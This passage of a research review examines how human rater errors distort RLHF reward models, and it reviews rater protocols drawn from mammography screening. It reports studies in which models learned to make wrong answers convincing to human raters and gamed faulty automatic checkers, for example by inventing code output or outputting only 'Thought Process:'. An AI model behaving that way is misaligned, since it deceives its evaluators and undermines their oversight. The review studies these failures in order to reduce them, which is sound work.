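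When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the AI for being correct, its work became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Wen's team presented their results as a side effect of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They accept that training on human approval can reward an AI for misleading people, but they argue that this set-up gave the AI little chance to learn anything else.

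During training on the question-answering task, the software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the AI's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. In the critics' own run of the original code, the trained AI gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

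Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both the AI and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the AI reason before answering. With enough information, the AI could earn a higher reward by answering correctly, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%.

To find out which change mattered, the critics went back to the shortened stories but kept the other improvements. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text did prevent the AI from learning to answer correctly. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which was the pattern they had used to identify the problem in the original code. The new model or the added reasoning must have helped remove that pattern, so the missing text can't be its only cause, although the critics say it is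 in their summary.

The critics also did not repeat the study with human raters. Only people's judgments would show whether an AI whose accuracy stays at 50% had become better at defending its wrong answers. The critics did not retrain the AI with the task-specific reward model either, though they expect the same problem because that model also had no access to the story.

Chandna and colleagues have a weaker case for the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the AI could write at most 384 tokens. They suggest that this token limit encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. But most of the descriptions were complete, and they did not rerun the training. Their evidence therefore challenges the rise in approved wrong programs, from 30% to 48%, less than any other part of the original result.

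In reply, Wen and colleagues defended both choices. They said shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and many companies lack the computing power of the leading labs. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long article in the time they have. They stood by calling the effect unintended, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

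The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. The raters in the experiment could search the story on their screens for three minutes, but the reward model had no access to it, so it was closer to a rater who never opens the document. Some raters may well work that way, but the original paper did not mention that its reward models lacked access to the story.

The critique does not change the finding that human raters with three minutes and the full passage approved more wrong answers after this training. It is still unclear how often a better-designed training process would produce such persuasive errors.

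The experiment also can't show how much of the problem was due to time, because everyone who tested the finished models had a time limit. The limits did not apply when people produced the training labels. The task-specific reward model learned from people whose instructions set no time limit, so hurried labels did not cause the result in that case. To measure the effect of time, researchers could randomly assign raters to judge the same outputs in three minutes, ten minutes or as long as they liked. If the unhurried raters approved no more wrong answers after RLHF than before, the time limit would explain the increase. If they still approved more, the arguments would be good enough to mislead even careful readers.

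## What rater errors do to a reward model

A reward model learns only from labels, which don't record whether a rater was tired, rushed or unable to see a flaw in an answer. Some rating errors average out over many labels, but others lead the model to score worse answers higher, however many labels the developer collects.

### Random errors shrink the scores

Suppose that every label has the same chance ε of coming out reversed. If careful raters would prefer answer A a share p of the time, the share of labels that favour A is

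$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$$

The 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors implied an error rate of about 16%. At that rate, a 90% preference appears in the labels as 77%, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap that is 44% too small.

| True preference for A | True gap in scores | Share of labels for A | Inferred gap | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
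| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.27 | 32% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 77% | 1.22 | 44% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 83% | 1.61 | 65% |

Large gaps shrink most, because even a unanimous preference would show up as only 84%. But the better answer still gets a majority if ε is below 50%. A developer who knows ε can calculate p from p′.

Random errors mainly increase the number of labels the developer needs. When two answers are close in quality, a label with error rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as an error-free one. At an error rate of 16%, that is 46%, so the developer needs about 2.2 times as many labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. The results still followed the same scaling trend, though slightly less closely, probably because it takes more comparisons to average out the errors. The conditions were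 favourable because the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

Extra labels do not help when raters share an error, as with the robot hand in front of the camera. Errors that are more common on some pairs than on others shrink the gaps between scores unevenly, which can put the scores in the wrong order.

### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a simple model of errors that vary from pair to pair. It describes each label by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the rater chooses one answer divided by the chance that the rater chooses the other:

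$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the true difference, the one a rater would find after considering everything relevant. Haste can lower the attention multiplier β, and if β is zero, the label does not depend on Δ. The default bias η covers influences such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. With η = 0 and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The model draws on "rational inattention", an economic theory in which people gather only as much information as seems worth the effort. β is one divided by what the theory calls the cost of information. Xing shows that the equation holds exactly in one special case and otherwise adopts it as a simplification, so the results below depend on the equation being roughly right.

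Suppose 55% of raters choose answer A, which gives log-odds of 0.2. Very different situations could produce that result:

| Situation | True difference Δ | Attention multiplier β | Default bias η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are almost equally good | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is far better, but the reason is hard to notice | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B is better, but A is in a format raters favour | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

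Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A standard reward model would score A above B by the same small margin in all three rows. But in the second row, raters who paid full attention would choose A 98% of the time, and in the third, raters without the bias would choose B 73% of the time.

The developer cannot tell these situations apart from labels alone. Xing proves that for any true values and any attention multipliers, some set of default biases reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even without default biases, suitable multipliers can make the choices fit any true values that rank the majority's choice higher in each pair. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind would help. The developer needs other evidence, such as whether the preference for A grows when raters have more time.

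Response times are another possible source of information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the true difference was known, Xing could estimate β for each person, and it varied sixfold. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, as people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But this was a simple visual task, and β in this experiment reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention.

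### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

If β is the same for every pair and there is no default bias, limited attention only shrinks the scores. If β varies, there may be no set of scores that fits the labels. Differences between scores add, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. We can therefore test whether any set of scores fits by checking that the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A.

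In Xing's example, the true values of three answers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Imagine that A is a long technical answer whose merits take work to see, while B and C are short and easy to compare. With u as a small number, the labels might look like this:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer if u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | u | u | 52% |
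| A against C | 2 | u/2 | u | 52% |
| B against C | 1 | 5u | 5u | 62% |

Every majority is right. But A's lead over B plus B's lead over C is 6u, whereas A's observed lead over C is only u, so no scores can match all three results. Training settles on a compromise. When the log-odds are small and each pair is equally common, the compromise is close to the scores with the smallest total squared error. With C fixed at 0, they are

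$$r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}u, \qquad r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}u$$

The reward model therefore ranks B above A, because B beat C clearly and A beat C only narrowly. Its scores miss each observed gap by 5u/3, for a total squared error of about 8.3u², while the best scores with A and B equal have an error of 9u².

Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct the ranking, because the calculation already assumes that the developer knows the choice rates exactly. Changing the proportions could correct it, because the ranking depends partly on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collected. The fit would put A first if the data contained more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair.

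Passing the loop test does not show that the scores measure quality. If raters give every concise answer the same unearned bonus, the differences in bonus cancel around a loop, just as differences in quality do. The log-odds still sum to zero, and the reward model learns the bonus as part of the score.

### Why information grows with the square of attention

Halving the attention multiplier halves how far the choice rate departs from an even split, at least when the log-odds are small. Random variation in the observed rate falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To detect half the departure, a developer therefore needs four times as many labels. Xing derives a minimum for the number n needed to decide which of two answers is better:

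$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the size of the true difference, and α is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong answer. If δ is one point and α is 5%, the minimum is four labels when β is 1, 324 when β is 0.1, and 32,400 when β is 0.01. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

When raters all miss the same difference between two answers, they may split evenly, and each new label is then little better than a coin toss. Methods that choose which pairs to send to raters may still favor such pairs, because in the Bradley–Terry model a label is most informative about the gap between two answers when raters are evenly split. Fewer, more careful comparisons would reveal more.

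### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs of AI models left 15,001 votes, on 74 pairs among 32 models. Cycles that no set of scores could represent accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Chance alone would produce some cycles, but when simulated voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

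A single score per model therefore does not fully describe these votes, although it comes close. After allowing for chance, the misfit was about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Ties made up 31% of the original votes, and counting each one as half a win for both models weakened the evidence to a borderline level (p = 0.06).

Uneven attention is only one possible cause of such a cycle. The theory is about rival answers to the same request, but the votes on each pair of AI models cover many requests. If one pair is compared mainly on coding questions and another mainly on creative writing, the results can form a cycle even if every voter is fully attentive. Differences in taste can also produce one. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

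Random mistakes can also make the loop test fail. If A is preferred to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. With 16% of labels reversed at random, the score gap between A and B appears as 1.22 points, as does the gap between B and C, while the gap between A and C appears as 1.60. For the scores to fit, the gap between A and C would have to be 2.44, the sum of the other two. They no longer fit, even though every pair had the same error rate.

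The breakdown by subject does not show what caused the excess cycles. The excess was largest for coding questions (8.1% against an expected 4.5%). Xing attributes this to the difficulty of judging code, but even this excess could be due to chance. There was no excess for mathematics, although mistakes there can also be hard to spot. Xing accepts that the votes are consistent with limited attention but do not show that it caused the cycles.

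### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose participants rarely noticed when their choices had been swapped, also tested how label errors affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's data and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, then used the results to train two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Both models then scored 8,552 comparisons whose labels Wu had not changed.

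The reward margin is how much higher the chosen answer scores than the rejected one, on average. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma's halved at about 33%. The formula for random errors predicts halving at 25% for nearly even pairs and 19% for pairs with a 90% preference, so DeBERTa took fewer reversals than predicted and Gemma took more. The margin evidently depends on the model and its training as well as on the labels.

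Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model scores the chosen answer higher, fell much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. A developer who checked only accuracy might not notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If all the scores halve, reinforcement learning behaves as if the penalty for drifting from the original model had doubled, and the developer can lower the penalty to compensate. It is more worrying when a different answer in a pair gets the higher score. With 10% of labels reversed, this happened in 11% of DeBERTa's test pairs. Its accuracy barely changed because nearly as many rankings became correct as became wrong. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

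Random label errors also strengthened the reward model's bias towards longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed, probably because the bias affected the ranking more as the labels became less informative.

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs reduced the average margin almost to zero in both models and changed which response DeBERTa scored higher in 40% of pairs. Reversing the largest-margin pairs left the average margin largely intact and changed DeBERTa's higher-scored response in 23%. This suggests that errors on close pairs, which are the errors raters are most likely to make, do far more damage than errors on clear ones.

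That result is puzzling because the label on a close pair is already nearly random, so reversing it should destroy little information, while reversing a clear label teaches the model something plainly false. Wu does not explain how the margins used to select the pairs were calculated. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports almost the opposite. The 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made the reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved it, apparently because many had been wrong to begin with. The finding about close pairs needs to be replicated with a clearly defined measure of closeness.

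### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu also tested whether damaged reward models lead to worse outputs. In best-of-N selection, an AI writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick one answer per prompt, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels.

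Selecting answers with a reward model trained on the original labels raised the average score by 0.335 points over picking at random. The gain shrank as more labels were reversed and disappeared at 50%. But every model trained with reversed labels gave its chosen answers higher scores as it had more answers to choose from.

Rising scores are no evidence of improvement, because the highest of many random scores is likely to be high. If scores were pure noise with a bell-curve distribution, the highest of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer therefore needs an independent measure of quality. Wu's measure was itself a reward model trained on imperfect human labels, so the test shows a loss relative to that model, not directly relative to what people want.

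### Why some studies find reward models robust

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels in four public datasets and concluded that reward models tolerate errors well until 30–40% of labels are reversed. With 30% reversed, models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the models look better than they are, because random guessing already gets 50% right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of that would leave it at about 55%.

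Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay high while the gaps between scores shrink. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy remained high as they reversed more labels, while the models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%. In one dataset the predictions became better calibrated, because the original model had been overconfident. Shen's results therefore agree with Wu's more than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

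Studies also count errors differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) defines 100% noise as all labels being random. A random label in a two-way choice is still right about half the time, so 25% noise in that study is closer to reversing 12% or 13% of labels. With 25% noise, a reward model's score on the RewardBench test fell only from 0.843 to 0.804.

Most experiments also add errors to labels that already contain some, as Anthropic's data does. If 25% of its labels were wrong to begin with, reversing 30% of all the labels at random would bring the share of wrong labels to 40%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) avoided this problem by using a large reward model to define the right answers and then introducing a known share of errors.

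They trained smaller language models on the resulting labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Below a 30% error rate, each 10-point increase in errors lowered the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong.

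Gao and colleagues found similar harm whether errors were spread evenly or concentrated on close pairs, which is further reason to doubt Wu's finding. Their study supports the view that a model can tolerate many independent errors, but it did not test errors that raters share, such as consistently favouring a visible feature like confidence or length.

### Training that allows for wrong labels

Several training methods try to correct for errors in the labels. If the developer knows the error rate ε, one option is to subtract the expected effect of reversed labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula for DPO:

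$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

L is the usual training penalty. When ε is 16%, the method multiplies L for the recorded label by 1.24 and subtracts 0.24 times L for the opposite label. As ε approaches 50%, both multipliers grow without limit, because the labels contain almost no information.

This correction treats every label alike. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight from 1 (trust it) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). The weight stays at 1 unless the model being trained disagrees with the label strongly enough. They tested their method, RW-DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with about 20,000 comparisons. The table shows win rates, scored by a reward model, against a model trained by ordinary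 DPO on the original labels.

| Method | 10% of labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Correction using the known error rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts each label | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods seem to undo the damage completely, though perhaps not mainly by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half of its flags were mistaken. PLC-DPO corrected reversed and unreversed labels about equally and still did as well as RW-DPO. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed.

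Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can find wrong labels. If a label is equally likely to be sound or reversed, the best possible guess will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the true gap between the answers. That is 27% for a gap of one point and 5% for a gap of three. When two answers are close, one label isn't enough to tell whether the rater made a mistake or had an unusual preference.

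Errors that depend on a feature of the answers are even harder to correct. In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured the error in the direction of the estimated preferences, where 0 is perfect. With these feature-dependent errors, ordinary training scored 0.59 and RW-DPO scored 0.57, compared with 0.15 for training on correct labels. RW-DPO recovered the size of the preferences better than their direction.

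*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) had more success with errors of this kind by estimating the chance that a label is wrong from features such as length. But someone has to identify the relevant feature first. If most raters reward invented sources, a method that treats unusual labels as likely errors may even discount the few raters who checked the sources.

### Optimising against what raters overlook

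Even a rare flaw can become common when a system selects for high scores. Suppose 2% of an AI's answers contain a persuasive falsehood that raters miss, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. If the system generates 64 answers and gives the user the highest-scoring one, the user gets a falsehood 73% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 64 contains it. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further, since each round of training makes high-scoring answers more common in the next.

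A flaw that raters overlook spreads when it makes an answer more appealing, as an invented statistic does, or when avoiding it would mean giving up something raters reward. For example, an answer that admits uncertainty may lose some of its appeal. If the flaw had no effect on the score, selection would leave its rate at 2%.

Wrong answers became more persuasive in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which is direct, though disputed, evidence of this process with human raters. In the partial observability model, the same process could also reward an AI for hiding failures. Most controlled experiments, however, use automatic checkers to mark answers right or wrong during training.

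*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to do sums with decimals, using a checker designed to make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing a particular word, the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and stopped improving too early. With "python", they wrote code and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the models learned to produce more of the kind it accepted.

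Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies of automatic checkers. The most important factor was whether the AI could discover an error and repeat it, rather than how often the checker erred at first. In one study, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning would follow. After training, 94% of the outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

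Random errors are also tolerable only up to a point. In one experiment, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so it is unclear how widely the results apply.

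Human raters are less predictable than these checkers, but a reward model can turn their occasional errors into a dependable way to earn reward. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the AI did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Such inconsistency may offer less protection in RLHF, where the AI usually trains against a reward model instead of the raters themselves. If a confident tone sways 60% of raters, the reward model can learn to give confident answers a higher score every time.

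## Rater protocols that reduce errors

Training methods that allow for wrong labels cope fairly well with random errors but poorly with errors that raters share, so developers have to deal with shared errors while collecting labels. Breast screening is the best-tested example of how to do this, because European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram, and later tests show which of them was right.

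### Two readers and an arbiter

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women whom 33 English centres screened in one year. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them for more tests, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration of the disagreements brought the final rate down to 4.08%, so double reading recalled fewer women than the first reader would have on their own. It also found more cancers, because the second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 detected (8.9%).

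Adding a second reader without an arbiter works more like loosening the criterion for recall. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 women, either reader could recall a woman alone. The second reader detected 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms.

Double reading requires a second reader for every mammogram, plus arbitration for the 3–4% of women on whom the readers disagree. The benefit is somewhat uncertain. The cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and usually less aggressive, so some might never have caused harm. The English figures also rest on the assumption that a single reader would have made the same decisions as the first reader, but someone who works alone might read differently.

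Second opinions help less if the second reader knows the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared English centres that hid the first decision from the second reader with centres that showed it. If the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. When the second reader copies a recall, the case never reaches the arbiter, who might have overturned it.

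Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women than centres that showed it (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. But their first readers also recalled fewer women, which hiding the decision cannot explain, so the centres must have differed in other ways. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. A junior rater who can see a senior colleague's label will probably do the same.

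Two independent readers can still miss cancers. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 20–25% of cancers diagnosed between screenings are visible on the earlier mammogram to reviewers who know about the later diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis makes the cancers easier to find, which inflates the figure, but both readers must have been able to see some of them.

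Disagreement between readers is a good guide to which cases deserve more review. At one breast-screening unit described in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), staff discussed 815 disputed cases and found 40 cancers, a rate of about 5%, compared with less than 1% of all women screened. Reviewing disputed preference labels is probably less useful, because the two AI answers may be about equally good, whereas a disputed mammogram still has a right answer.

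### Majority votes and weighted votes

The simplest way to combine preference labels is a majority vote. If three raters each err independently with probability e, the majority errs with probability

$$e_3 = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

At the 16% error rate implied by the agreement among OpenAI's contractors, a majority vote of three raters is wrong about 7% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 3%. A developer can get the three-rater result with fewer labels by asking for a third only when the first two differ. At this error rate, that happens for 27% of pairs, so the average pair needs 2.27 labels instead of three.

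Majority voting does not reduce errors that all raters share. In the earlier example, every rater misses a convincing falsehood in 10% of pairs and errs independently on 18.4% of the rest. A single rater is wrong 27% of the time and a majority of three 18%, but a majority of a thousand would still be wrong 10% of the time. If raters represent a divided public, a majority vote also removes the minority's view from the data.

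In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more accurate raters more weight. It starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each rater departs from them. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater errs 5% of the time and two others err 30% of the time. Their majority vote is wrong 11% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. The ideal weight for each rater's vote is the natural logarithm of (1 − e)/e, where e is the rater's error rate. This gives 2.9 for the best rater and 0.8 for each of the others, so the best rater outvotes the other two and the error rate falls to 5%.

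Like other methods that judge raters by their agreement with the rest, this one can give less weight to the few who check sources. It also needs raters who have labelled many of the same items, so it can't be used on datasets with one label per pair.

### Gold items and hidden repeats

Gold items can reveal errors that raters share because the correct labels do not come from the raters. A developer can make one for preference data by copying a sound answer and planting a false statement in the copy. The original is then the better answer, even if most raters choose the copy.

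A small set of gold items gives only a rough estimate of one rater's error rate. On 40 items, a rater whose true error rate is 16% could easily score anywhere from 5% to 27%. Forty items are therefore enough to identify a careless rater but not to rank two decent ones. Results pooled across a team are much more precise. Gold items also test only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, and they stop working if raters learn to recognise them.

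Hidden repeats need no right answer, so they also work for matters of taste. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues used them in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a phrase that AI-written papers overuse. Two researchers each labelled 1,000 sentences as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. Each also saw 80 of the sentences a second time, under new identifiers and mixed in with the rest. One gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 (76%), and the other to 67 (84%).

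With so few repeats, the difference between the two researchers could be chance. The repeats were more useful for checking whether the researchers disagreed with each other more than with themselves. They agreed with each other on 74% of all sentences, not much less often than each agreed with themselves. But they agreed with each other far less than with themselves about which sentences were annoying, which suggests a real difference in taste. The repeats added 8% to the work. The researchers judged single sentences, so these percentages do not apply to comparisons of AI answers.

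Zamaraeva and colleagues also showed the sentences to each person in a different random order. This takes almost no effort and spreads any drift in a rater's standards evenly over old and new papers, so comparisons between them stay fairly sound. It does not stop the drift itself, and one of the two raters labeled more sentences annoying in the second batch. When a pair comes up again in preference data, a developer can also swap the positions of the two answers to test for position bias and consistency at once.

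An "unsure" option keeps some guesses out of the data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". But the option also leaves fewer usable labels and introduces a new difference between raters, since some choose it far more readily than others. A developer could reduce this problem by asking raters to choose every time and separately recording how sure they are.

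Some faults escape all these checks because they don't show up in any single comparison. The phrase appeared about eight times each in the 2026 papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues studied. Each researcher found only about a tenth of these uses annoying, but roughly half the papers contained at least one that annoyed a given researcher. Human and AI raters of open preference datasets tended to favour answers that contained the phrase. The researchers conjecture that pairwise comparison rewards the phrase in one answer but doesn't measure the annoyance of reading it repeatedly. To catch such habits, a developer would have to show raters many answers by the same model.

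### Checks on whether a preference exists

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a label reflects a stable preference:

1. Ask about the same item in another session. Large changes suggest that the rater had no preference.
2. Ask about an equivalent item in different words. Large changes suggest that the rater formed a view on the spot, from whatever stood out.
3. Change the order of presentation. If the answer changes with it, the rater may be choosing with little effort.
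4. Ask about several items that involve the same value, and see whether the rater takes a consistent position.

They suggest excluding labels that show no preference or giving them less weight, and rewording the question if people build their answers from its wording. Raters who each interpret the question differently but consistently would still pass all four tests. To find these differences, developers would need to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

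A variant of the second test works much like a gold item. The PluriHarms data included four pairs of similar requests in which one request was clearly more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of cases, a rater scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. Researchers can count this as a mistake without knowing the right score for either request.

Recruiting raters more carefully probably won't remove the need to test their consistency. In the PluriHarms data, raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that testing every item would be expensive, so they suggest repeating a small subset. It is still unclear how much testing is worth paying for.

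### Screens, sessions, time and rare defects

Changing raters' working conditions can prevent some errors that a vote would only average out. The studies behind the following measures used medical images, search displays or relevance judgments, and none tested the measure on preference labels.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pattern before each session | Glare hides faint targets in artificial images | A short check | Flaws that the interface does not show |
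| Breaks and session limits | Mixed results on X-rays, CT scans and mammograms | Time to warm up again | Mistakes by rested raters |
| Time budget for a whole batch | Very short limits reduce accuracy on relevance | More paid hours | Falsehoods that convince careful readers |
| Planted defects with feedback | Volunteers miss fewer targets when targets are common | More items to judge | More false alarms, and defects of a kind nobody planted |

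A session limit can be too strict. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that CO-OPS trial researchers recommended batches of up to 60 mammograms, because readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on and found just as many cancers. In stricter raters, a drop in false alarms could come with more missed defects. Gold items spread evenly over the session would reveal this.

The time allowed for a batch should depend on the length and difficulty of its items. A developer can set it by timing raters in a pilot with no time limit.

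The most promising way to help raters catch rare defects is to include more of them in the items they rate. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short blocks of practice with common targets and feedback on their answers. The volunteers then kept a better criterion for deciding whether a target was present when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. If 100 of 10,000 pairs contain a serious defect, adding 1,000 defective pairs raises the share from 1% to 10% and adds 10% to the work. The added pairs can also serve as gold items. The developer must leave them out of the training data, or at least label them from the known answer.

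### Help from AI in reading mammograms

For decades, radiologists have used software to mark suspicious areas on images. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a British trial from 2008 with an older kind of software. One reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers without it found 7.06. But the single reader called back more women for further tests (3.9% against 3.4%).

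Newer AI has done better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them look for cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In interim results, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

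Part of the gain in sensitivity may come from finding cancers that would have been slow to appear. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The rate of cancers that appeared after a clear screening result fell by much less than this increase, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, and the fall could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Finding them early could still save lives, but the trial has not yet shown this. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of sending difficult cases to two readers from the benefit of the AI's help with detection.

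AI assistance can also mislead people through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

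| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read these mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many they would have got right alone. In a 2026 study led by Yan Chen, by contrast, ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intently.

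Copying the AI does not explain all of Chen's results. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy area, readers were less likely to raise a false alarm than when they worked alone, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software displayed a score beside each mark, some as low as 10 out of 100. Readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. If so, the AI made them more reluctant to report abnormalities in general, which reduced false alarms and increased misses.

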